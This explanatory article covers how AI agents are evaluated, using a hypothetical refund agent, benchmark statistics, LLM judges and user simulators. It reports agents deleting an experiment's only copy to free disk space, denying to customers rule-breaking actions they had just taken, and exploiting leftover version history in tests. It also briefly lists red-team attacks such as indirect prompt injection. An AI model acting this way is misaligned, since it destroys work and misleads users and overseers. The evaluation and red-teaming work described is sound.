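# Evaluating AI Agents Before and After Release: Offline Tests, Canary Releases and Adversarial Testing

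## What is being tested when an AI agent is evaluated, and by which methods?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. It can look up an order, change a booking, edit a program or move money, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. The model reads the situation so far and requests an action, then the software carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model stops requesting actions or the software ends it. Companies use agents for customer service, programming, research and office work. Evaluating an agent means finding out how often it does its job, how it fails, and how much damage its failures cause.

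A hypothetical online shop has a refund agent that handles 20,000 customer sessions a day and resolves 80% of them. (All figures about the shop are illustrative.) The agent has five tools, which find an order, check the customer's identity, fetch the shop's refund policy, refund the customer's card, and pass the session to staff. It is permitted to refund up to $100 without approval.

A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. The model requests the identity check, the order and the policy, then requests a payment of $40, then writes that the money is on its way. The trace is the full record of that run, including every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards, in this case whether $40 left the shop's account. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent, which may end by saying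 the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. The grader decides whether the run succeeded. It can be code that reads the payment ledger, a second language model that reads the trace (an LLM judge), or a person.

Three failures matter most to the shop. The agent may refuse a refund that the policy allows, perhaps because it miscounts the days since delivery. It may refund too much, such as the whole order when only one item was faulty. Or someone may obtain a refund by fraud, for example by inventing a lost parcel or using another customer's details. Only the wrong refusal is likely to produce a complaint, because an overpaid customer has little reason to write in and a fraudster has none. The other two failures can therefore go unnoticed among the 80% of sessions that count as resolved.

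### The thing under test is a combination

Evaluating an agent tests a model together with its harness, the surrounding software that includes its instructions, tools, memory and control loop. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only the harness changed. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. In another, cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. The gap was wider still on the office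 workflows in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% in the best of four harnesses and 69.8% in the worst. The score of another model, GLM-5.1, varied by less than a point.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models, but theirs is a position paper that uses cases that make the point as strongly as possible. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports more mixed results from a controlled experiment. It ran four models in five harnesses on the same 156 customer cases at a simulated bank and measured how often the agent followed the bank's rules. The gap between the best and worst harness was 11.5 percentage points for one model but only 1.9 points for another, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and it averaged 4.8 points across all four models. Some faults persisted in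 every harness, above all miscounting days against a 14-day limit. The harness can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, and a team can only find out by testing its own combination of model and harness.

Permissions are part of the combination too. If the shop raised the refund limit from $100 to $1,000, the model and its instructions would stay the same and most test scores would barely change, but the worst single mistake would cost ten times as much.

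A change to any part therefore makes a new version, even if it is only one line. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that asked for at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. Later, while investigating users' complaints about quality, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see each one's effect and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction four days after its release. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* promises a broad set of evaluations for every future change to those instructions. The shop should likewise treat adding "please be brief" to its agent's prompt as a release.

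### Why ordinary software tests fall short

Evaluating an AI agent has little in common with testing ordinary software. An ordinary software test gives a program a fixed input and checks for a fixed output, and a program that passes today should pass tomorrow unless someone changes the code.

The same agent does different things when given the same task repeatedly. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 19 office tasks ten times each. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 across repeats and the details passed to those tools (dates, search terms, amounts) scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a test that expects a particular sentence will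 fail good runs. Variation in the details did little harm, but agents got 90.2% of runs right where the sequence of tools was stable and 61.2% where it was not.

An agent's overall score also varies from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve configurations ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. The best and worst of the ten scores for the same unchanged configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero did not help, because the system that runs the model also introduces small variations. For the shop, a real loss of two points would mean 400 fewer resolved sessions a day, and one pass through 500 tasks could easily miss it. Evaluators therefore repeat each task several times.

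Customers also write to the refund agent in their own words instead of filling in the fields of a web form. They send half-sentences, two requests in one message, photographs, threats to shop elsewhere, and dates such as "the Tuesday before last". Nobody can list every possible message in advance, and vague requests make agents less predictable. In Yagubyan's experiment, consistency in the details fell from 0.72 on clear requests to 0.52 on ambiguous ones.

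An agent's errors on a long task are not independent, so its chance of completing the task can't be calculated by simply multiplying the average success rates of the steps. If errors were independent, an agent that got each step right 99% of the time would complete a 20-step task 0.99<sup>20</sup> of the time, or about 82%. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used labels that marked each step of an agent's run as right or wrong. In programming tasks, the agent got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In general computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this difference is surely due to errors in one step causing errors in the next. Part may be due to hard tasks producing many errors, and the comparison alone does not separate the two effects.

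Clustering of this kind can make agents pass long tasks more often than they would if failures were independent. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of short tasks on their own, which under independence implies a pass rate of about 35% for chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Lenient grading explains some of the gap, because the grader checked only the last task in a chain and the earlier tasks that later work depended on. Clustering may also contribute, since concentrating failures in a few runs leaves more runs without any. Whatever the cause, evaluators can't work out an agent's reliability on a whole job by multiplying its scores on the pieces, so they need to test it on the whole job.

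Agents also act on the world, and some actions are hard to undo. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark counted the run as solved. The conversation can also misrepresent what the agent did. In Huyut's simulated bank, the agent broke a rule in 287 runs, and in 26% of these it told the customer that it had not done what it had just done. Typically it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that the deadline had passed and it could not help. The customer's second message followed a script that assumed a refusal, which may have prompted the denial, so Huyut treats the percentage as approximate. A grader that read only the messages would have marked these runs as correct refusals. The grader therefore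 has to check the tool calls and the outcome, and the test needs a copy of the payment system in which mistakes do no harm.

Finally, an agent can change even when its owner has changed nothing. Most companies rent their model from a provider and reach it over the internet at a fixed address, called an endpoint. With ordinary software components, a team chooses when to adopt a new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider can alter a hosted model's weights, safety policies or servers behind the same endpoint. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the first token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, and none on OpenAI's 19. The method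 cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether any customer would have noticed. The shop's other suppliers can cause the same problem, for instance when a courier changes the format of its tracking data. A change in users, tools, data or the model that alters performance without a deliberate release is called drift.

### Four methods and the questions they answer

Teams draw on four main methods, usually together, since each misses faults that another can catch.

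**Offline evaluation** means running an agent on a prepared set of tasks to see whether it can do them, without affecting real users. The idea comes from research on search engines and recommender systems, where researchers score a new ranking method on stored queries and past clicks before any user sees it. The shop would write out the cracked-kettle case and many others, supply a mock order database, and have a grader check the mock ledger after each run. Offline tests are well suited to finding wrong refusals and overpayments, because the author of each task knows the right payment. However, a good score covers only the cases that somebody thought to include, and Anthropic warns of false confidence when those cases differ from real use.

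**A canary release** gives a new version to a small share of real traffic, and the team widens or withdraws it according to what it measures. The method comes from web operations and tests whether the new version does better or worse for these users. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large web services, recommends it because test environments never match the live service exactly, so some defects will get through. If the shop sends 5% of sessions to a new version, a fault reaches 1,000 customers a day instead of 20,000, and a rollback returns them all to the old version. Google describes canarying as effectively an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions on real users. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, advises keeping the two separate, because a canary should reveal breakage within minutes or hours,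 while an A/B test may need days to establish a difference.

A *canary string* is a unique run of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that AI developers can filter those files out of training data. It is unrelated to a canary release, which involves live users. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a 2022 benchmark, and lists several leading models that have since reproduced its string, a sign that the filtering has been patchy. Canary strings also help show whether a model saw a benchmark before being tested on it.

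**Red-teaming** is a deliberate attempt to make the agent fail or do harm, in order to find weaknesses. Armed forces used "red teams" to play the enemy in exercises, and computer security specialists adopted the practice to probe their own systems. Testers at the shop might pose as the owner of somebody else's order, insist that a manager has already approved the payment, or hide instructions in an email that the agent will read (indirect prompt injection). Averages are misleading here because a trick that honest customers would never stumble on leaves the 80% resolution rate unchanged, even though a fraudster who finds it can use it repeatedly.

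**Production monitoring** is the continuous measurement of the released agent on real traffic to check that it still works. It also comes from web operations, where engineers watch error rates and response times. The shop would track the agent's resolution rate, the total it pays out, and complaints, and staff would read a sample of traces. Monitoring covers what customers really ask, including requests that no test author imagined, but it finds problems only after they have affected someone. Real requests also come without known correct answers to compare against. If the average refund rises slowly over a month, the cause may be a bad batch of kettles or an agent that has begun to overpay, and the shop can't tell which from the payment totals alone.

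## How is an offline evaluation built, and how precise is it?

The value of an offline evaluation depends on how well people write the tasks and grade the runs, and on how many runs they can do.

### From a complaint to a task

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. This is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Suppose the refund shop accepts complaints within 30 days of delivery, and a customer whose kettle arrived on 3 March reports a crack on 2 April. That is day 30, but the agent counts 31 and refuses the refund. To turn this failure into a task, an employee writes down the order record, the policy, the date of the conversation, and what the customer knows and wants. A second language model usually plays the customer, since the agent may ask questions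 that a fixed script would not answer.

The task needs a success criterion clear enough that two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict. "Resolve the complaint fairly" is too vague, but "Exactly $40 goes to the customer's card and no other money leaves the account" is clear enough, provided the policy states whether the delivery fee is refundable. If the shop's staff disagree about the fee, nobody can expect the agent to get it right, and the shop should fix the policy before testing the agent.

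Next the employee records a reference solution, a run known to be correct, and confirms that every grader accepts it. This shows that the task is solvable and that the graders work. It is also useful to check that an agent that does nothing fails. Such an agent will fail the kettle task, but it will pass a task where the right answer is to refuse, unless a grader also looks for an explanation to the customer. The shop still needs tasks that end in refusal, because a team that tests only deserved refunds may, after many rounds of changes, end up with an agent that gives everyone a refund. Anthropic faced the same problem with web search in its Claude app, and wrote tests both for questions that call for a search and for questions that Claude should answer without searching.

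Every trial (one attempt at one task) starts from a fresh copy of the mock shop. If the $40 payment from the first trial were still in the ledger, the agent in the next trial would rightly decline to pay again, and the grader would mark it wrong. Leftover data can also inflate scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials.

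Code should do the grading wherever possible, because it is cheap and fast and returns the same result every time. For the kettle, a few lines of code compare the ledger before and after the run. A grader that reads the trace covers what the ledger can't show, such as whether the agent checked the customer's identity before paying. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author did not foresee. The grader should fail a run that skips the identity check, even if the right person gets the money, but it should allow the agent to read the policy before or after the order.

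An LLM judge can assess questions such as whether the agent explained its decision clearly. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each question and letting each judge answer "Unknown". On tasks with several parts, partial credit gives an agent that verified the customer and found the order but failed to pay a higher score than one that got nothing right.

At first the agent will fail many of these tasks, which measure its capability and show the team what to improve. Once the agent passes a task reliably, the task moves into the regression suite, where the pass rate should stay near 100%. The team reruns that suite after every change, including changes that look like obvious improvements. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) appended generic rules to the prompts of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The model then passed only 9 of 30 tasks that required properly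 cited answers, down from 26. Stricter instructions about output format did improve its results on a different set of tasks that involved extracting data from text.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators summarise repeated trials of a task with two measures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a task has the same success probability p on every trial and the trials are independent, then:

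pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

pass^k = p<sup>k</sup>

At p = 75% and k = 3, pass@k is 98% and pass^k is 42%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can discard two bad drafts. The refund agent gets one attempt per customer, so pass^k suits it better. Pass^k is the chance that three customers with the same cracked kettle all get their money back.

These formulas hold for a single task. Applying them to a suite's average score gives wrong answers when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always passes half of its tasks and passes the other half 50% of the time. Its average score is 75%, from which the formula gives a pass^3 of 42%, but its true average pass^3 is 56%. In the programming experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt in one harness. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^5 would have been 0.5% and its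 pass@5 88%. The measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%.

Evaluators therefore estimate both measures for each task and then average over tasks. If c of a task's m trials succeeded, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. For a task with 8 successes in 10 trials, the estimated pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%.

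### How small a loss can 500 tasks reveal?

Suppose the shop has 500 independent tasks and its agent passes 80% of them, with one trial each (all figures for the shop in this section are illustrative). The standard error of that score is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, about plus or minus 3.5 points. If the shop tests a new version on a different set of 500 tasks, that score has a standard error of the same size, and the interval on the difference between the two versions is about plus or minus 5 points, too wide to reliably detect a loss of 2 points.

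*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the number of measurements needed per version: 16 × sd² / gap², where sd is the standard deviation of one measurement and gap is the difference to detect. This number gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. A single pass-or-fail result at an 80% pass rate has a standard deviation of 0.4, so finding a gap of 0.02 takes 6,400 tasks per version.

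Even that figure assumes the tasks are independent. If the 500 tasks were 100 complaints in five phrasings each, an agent that miscounts the days in one phrasing would probably miscount them in the other four. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group of five, the interval on a single score widens from 3.5 points to about 6. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered tasks and recommends comparing two models question by question.

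That comparison is called pairing. Both versions attempt the same tasks, so hard tasks lower both scores, and the difference between the scores depends only on the tasks that one version passed and the other failed. Suppose the new version fails 14 tasks that the old one passed, and passes 4 that the old one failed. The net loss is 10 of the 500 tasks, or 2 points. Its standard error is roughly √(14 + 4) / 500, or 0.85 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a loss of 3.7 and excludes zero. For pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss if the versions are equally good. In that case, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the same test but counts a task as solved only if the agent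 solved it on every repeated run.

The shop would be lucky to see only eighteen disagreements, though. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. An agent that varied this much would get different results on about 110 of the 500 tasks if the shop ran it twice unchanged. Pairing single runs would then narrow the interval on the difference only from 5 points to about 4.2.

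Repeated trials average out that remaining luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole suite per version, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Nine paired runs shrink the shop's interval to about plus or minus 1.4 points, which is narrow enough to detect a 2-point loss. These runs show which version is better on the 500 tasks, but they don't measure how closely the tasks resemble what customers ask.

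Many published scores are reported less carefully than this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Wang (2025), which showed that paired analysis can be several times more powerful, and Messing (2026), which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Regression suites can detect smaller changes, because a pass rate near 100% varies less by chance. At 99% on 500 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 0.9 points, and a measured fall to 97% is larger than chance would normally produce.

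### Checking the judge

An LLM judge makes mistakes, so the shop has to test it against people. Staff label a sample of runs as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the shop then compares their labels with the judge's. Sensitivity is the share of bad runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it does not flag. Overall agreement is a poor substitute for these two measures because, if 9% of runs are bad, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the staff 91% of the time.

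The judge's flags consist of the bad runs it catches and the good runs it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

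Suppose the judge flags 12% of the refund agent's runs, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of bad runs is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 runs, the judge would flag about 75 bad runs and 45 good ones, and miss about 19 bad runs.

The corrected figure is less exact than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the combined uncertainty. If the judge graded 2,000 runs and staff had labelled 100 good runs and 100 bad ones, the result would be 9.3% plus or minus about 5.6 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because good runs are so common that a small change in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate a lot. A specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.95 would raise the estimate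 to 11.7%. Splitting the same 200 labels by the paper's proposed rule, into about 160 good runs and 40 bad ones, would reduce the uncertainty to plus or minus about 4.8 points.

The shop could get an even narrower interval, about 4 points, if staff ignored the judge and counted the bad runs in a random sample of 200 they labelled themselves. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. After correction, none of the judges beat the same number of human labels used directly. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer, and on an easier benchmark even the small GPT-4.1-mini beat the human labels. Newer models may well do so more often.

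An LLM judge saves the most labour when a team labels one sample and reuses it to calibrate the judge for each new version. This only works if the judge makes the same mistakes on each version's runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions. In biology, both judges were far better at grading one model's answers than the other's, and a comparison that used one calibration for both models favoured the weaker model with high confidence.

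The refund agent could produce the same error. Suppose a new version makes as many mistakes as the old one but describes them more smoothly, so that the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.60. The judge now flags 10.1% of runs, and the old correction gives an estimated true rate of 6.8%. The shop would conclude that the rate had fallen by 2.5 points when it had not changed. It should therefore label some fresh runs from each version before using a judge's score to decide on a release.

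### Running fewer tasks

Running 500 tasks nine times for each of two versions takes 9,000 trials, and agents are slow. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) examines how much of this work a team can skip, using an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run of the agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. From the results of 574 such runs over 52 days, the study used the earlier half to set up four shortcuts and the later half to test them.

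Random sampling runs a random selection of the questions and reports their pass rate. Caching runs only the questions whose results varied over the previous week and reuses the usual result for the rest. A fixed subset is chosen once, using past results. To choose theirs, She and Lin sorted the questions by difficulty, cut the list into equal bands and took one question from the middle of each. Adaptive testing, which some computerised exams use, picks each question based on the answers so far and then predicts the results of the questions it skipped. Its simple form gives each run of the agent one ability score, and a more complex form gives it several.

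The table shows the average error, in percentage points, relative to the score from a full run. Caching can't be set to an exact number of questions, so its row uses the closest settings.

| Method | About 100 questions | About 200 questions | About 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 |
| Random sampling | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Fixed subset by difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
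| Adaptive, one ability score | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive, several ability scores | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

Caching probably does badly because it treats results as unchanged on questions the agent used to pass or fail consistently, and those are the questions where a better or worse version may well differ. It still ranked the runs in roughly the right order.

Adaptive testing with several ability scores was the most accurate at every size, but Meta's team deployed the fixed subsets. Adaptive testing must wait for one answer before choosing the next question, while the team's evaluation system runs questions in parallel. A fixed subset also has a known cost and puts the same questions to every version, so engineers can see which results changed. When She and Lin tested whether fixed subsets would remain useful, those built from one day of past runs worked about as well as those built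 from four weeks. On five other families of agents, 200-question subsets had an average error of 1.47 points without new calibration, compared with 1.86 for random sampling.

For a team in the shop's position, an average error of 1.4 points is large compared with a 2-point loss, although some of that error may cancel when both versions answer the same questions. She and Lin did not measure how often a subset would miss a regression or reverse a release decision. They advise running the full benchmark periodically to check how far the subset's results have drifted from the full results.

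### When the test is wrong

Running more trials does not correct a faulty task or grader. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After repairs, and in a less constrained harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not report how much of the gain came from the harness.

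Such faults are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applied a checklist to ten agent benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass a task without the intended skill or fail it despite having that skill, and in seven the grading did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded.

Expert review does not catch everything either. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models cross-check the instructions, reference solutions and graders of ScienceAgentBench, whose 102 tasks had been through several rounds of review. The benchmark's makers confirmed 12 defects. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in chemical notation, but the grader searched for their names. Checking 50 complex tasks in a second benchmark cost under $15, which almost any team can afford, though people still have to verify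 the findings.

People who reread the traces also find runs that were wrongly marked as failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the job but the grader rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was broken. They reviewed only failures, so their results can't be used to estimate how many passes were undeserved.

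In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark close to the refund agent's work, the grader can pass agents that failed. To find the correct final state of the database, it replays the reference solution in the agent's own environment and doesn't restore the previous state. The benchmark's own runner avoids this problem by recording the agent's database first. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, rescored the sessions after they had ended, using a separate harness that read a database already containing the right answer. Over 4,320 sessions, the apparent success rate was 94.3%. The corrected rate was 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first. In the shop, the same error would occur if the grader paid the $40 itself, then passed the agent because $40 was missing from the account.

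According to Anthropic, a task that no agent ever passes is usually broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) supports a weaker version of that rule. Every agent failed 125 of the candidate tasks for a benchmark of command-line work. After review, 78 of these still counted as genuinely unsolved, 14 had broken reference solutions, and the other 33 had other problems or no proof that a solution existed. These tasks were meant to be very hard, however, so a shop whose agent never passes a simple refund task has more reason to suspect the task.

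Tests also decay after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. The benchmark's makers had reviewed and adversarially tested it before publishing it. In 57% of the repaired tasks, the instructions didn't match the grader, and 43% had broken because outside software or websites had changed (some had both faults). The repairs moved agents' scores by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places, though the overall order changed little.

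Time limits also distort scores. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in the benchmark's own. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed far more time, because the benchmark's harness was slower and had mainly been running out of time. Speed may deserve its own score for a refund agent, since customers will only wait so long, but including it in the pass rate hides whether the team needs to fix slow responses or wrong ones.

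Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbering each release of a benchmark and publishing what changed. The shop should do the same with its own test suite. Whenever it repairs a grader, it also has to rerun both the old and new versions of the agent, because otherwise a higher score caused by the repair can be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

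## How well do offline scores predict results with real users?

The refund agent passes 80% of its 500 test tasks and resolves 80% of its live sessions (figures for the shop in this section are illustrative). These rates measure different things, and they may match only because several errors cancelled out. Staff chose the test tasks, which may not reflect what customers write. A test run passes only if the right sum leaves the mock account, but a live session counts as resolved even if the agent overpays a customer or refunds a fraudster.

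An offline score can predict the level of live performance (what share of sessions will go well) or its direction (whether a new version will do better than the old one). A team choosing between versions mainly needs the direction. A test that overstates every version's performance by ten points still ranks the versions correctly, but a test that overstates one version's performance more than the other's can rank them wrongly.

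### Requests and histories that tests leave out

Test tasks tend to be tidier than real requests. Many programming benchmarks take their tasks from GitHub issues, in which developers describe a bug formally for other developers. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) argues that people write differently to a chat assistant, and that benchmarks built from issues therefore overestimate agents, especially at fixing bugs. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark from real sessions with the open-source agent OpenClaw, similarly point out that real requests often depend on the user's own computer and don't fully state what the user wants.

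A company can reduce this mismatch by taking tasks from its own traffic. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, takes tasks from its engineers' sessions, keeps the descriptions short and replaces the tasks every few months. Jain reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the resulting ranking of models follows the company's live measurements more closely than public benchmarks do. However, Cursor is reporting on its own test, and its engineers may not be typical users. If the shop takes its tasks from complaints, its sample will be biased too, with many wrong refusals and few overpayments, unless staff also draw sessions at random.

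Offline tests also leave out what an agent may already know about the user. Every trial starts from a fresh copy of the mock shop, so the agent has no record of the test customer. A live agent may have notes from two earlier conversations about the same kettle.

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured how much a user's own account changes a chatbot's answers. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any history. On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, the answers users received varied more than the answers generated without history. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. The other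 four prompts came from benchmarks of knowledge and ethics, and on one medical question, users received all four possible answers.

Wang and colleagues chose four benchmark questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so those results exaggerate the problem. The chat apps may also add their own instructions, so memory may not explain the whole difference. A further experiment avoided both problems by placing invented profiles or other people's chat histories before 514 benchmark questions. One model's score varied across ten simulated users by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. The models were older and only answered questions, so the size of the effect may differ for a current agent that takes actions. The remedy still applies to such an agent, because the shop can write earlier contacts into the starting state of some tasks and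 start every trial of a task from that same state.

### Customers played by language models

In the shop's tests, a language model plays the customer, and it is usually easier to serve than a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people, who role-played the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and the highest was 77.8%.

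Differences between the transcripts of simulated and human customers may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers together at the start, and to try another approach politely where a person might say "This is ridiculous". More capable models did not reliably behave more like people. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues described the differences to GPT-5-mini and told it to behave more like a person, which made some of its habits more human but reduced the overall resemblance.

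Their human study used a single agent, so it can't show whether easy customers change which of two agents scores higher. They plausibly could, because a version of the refund agent that asks good questions gains nothing when the customer has already volunteered every answer.

Changing the simulator can also change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgrades its simulator between two tests could mistake a higher score for an improvement in the agent.

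Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had always passed. This selection made the average simulated success rate 50%, and the agent's rate with American participants was close to that, at 45.2%. However, the simulated rates at some difficulty levels were much too low or too high. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. Part of the first error probably comes from how the tasks were selected, because an agent that occasionally succeeds can still fail five times in a row.

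The agent also succeeded with 50.6% of tasks when participants spoke Standard American English, but only 39.4% when they spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulation was less accurate for the second group too, with an average error across difficulty levels of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first. A test with one simulated personality would not have shown this difference between the groups.

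Real customers can also give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated buyers with 2,790 real sales conversations with recorded purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. A refund agent that asks so many questions that real customers give up might pass every simulated task, because the simulated customer keeps answering.

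Training a simulator on real conversations may help. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), small models fine-tuned to imitate real customers scored well on realism, while the larger GPT-4o mini, which was only prompted, scored very low. But in Zhou and colleagues' study, the four models that others had trained to imitate people did worse overall than most general-purpose models, and often could not follow the role-play instructions. The domain may matter. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which used 1,000 real dialogues from 16 kinds of chatbot application, found that simulated users miss some domain-specific behaviour. A simulator trained on conversations from elsewhere may therefore not reproduce how the shop's customers behave.

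Zhou and colleagues advise using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and a range of difficulty. If the agents rank in the same order with people as in simulation, a team has some reason to trust the larger comparison.

### Graders that reward the wrong thing

Even a realistic task gives a misleading score if its grader accepts work that users would reject. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and it grades an agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) by running the project's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied whether patches that pass those tests are good enough to use. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without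 knowing who or what had written them.

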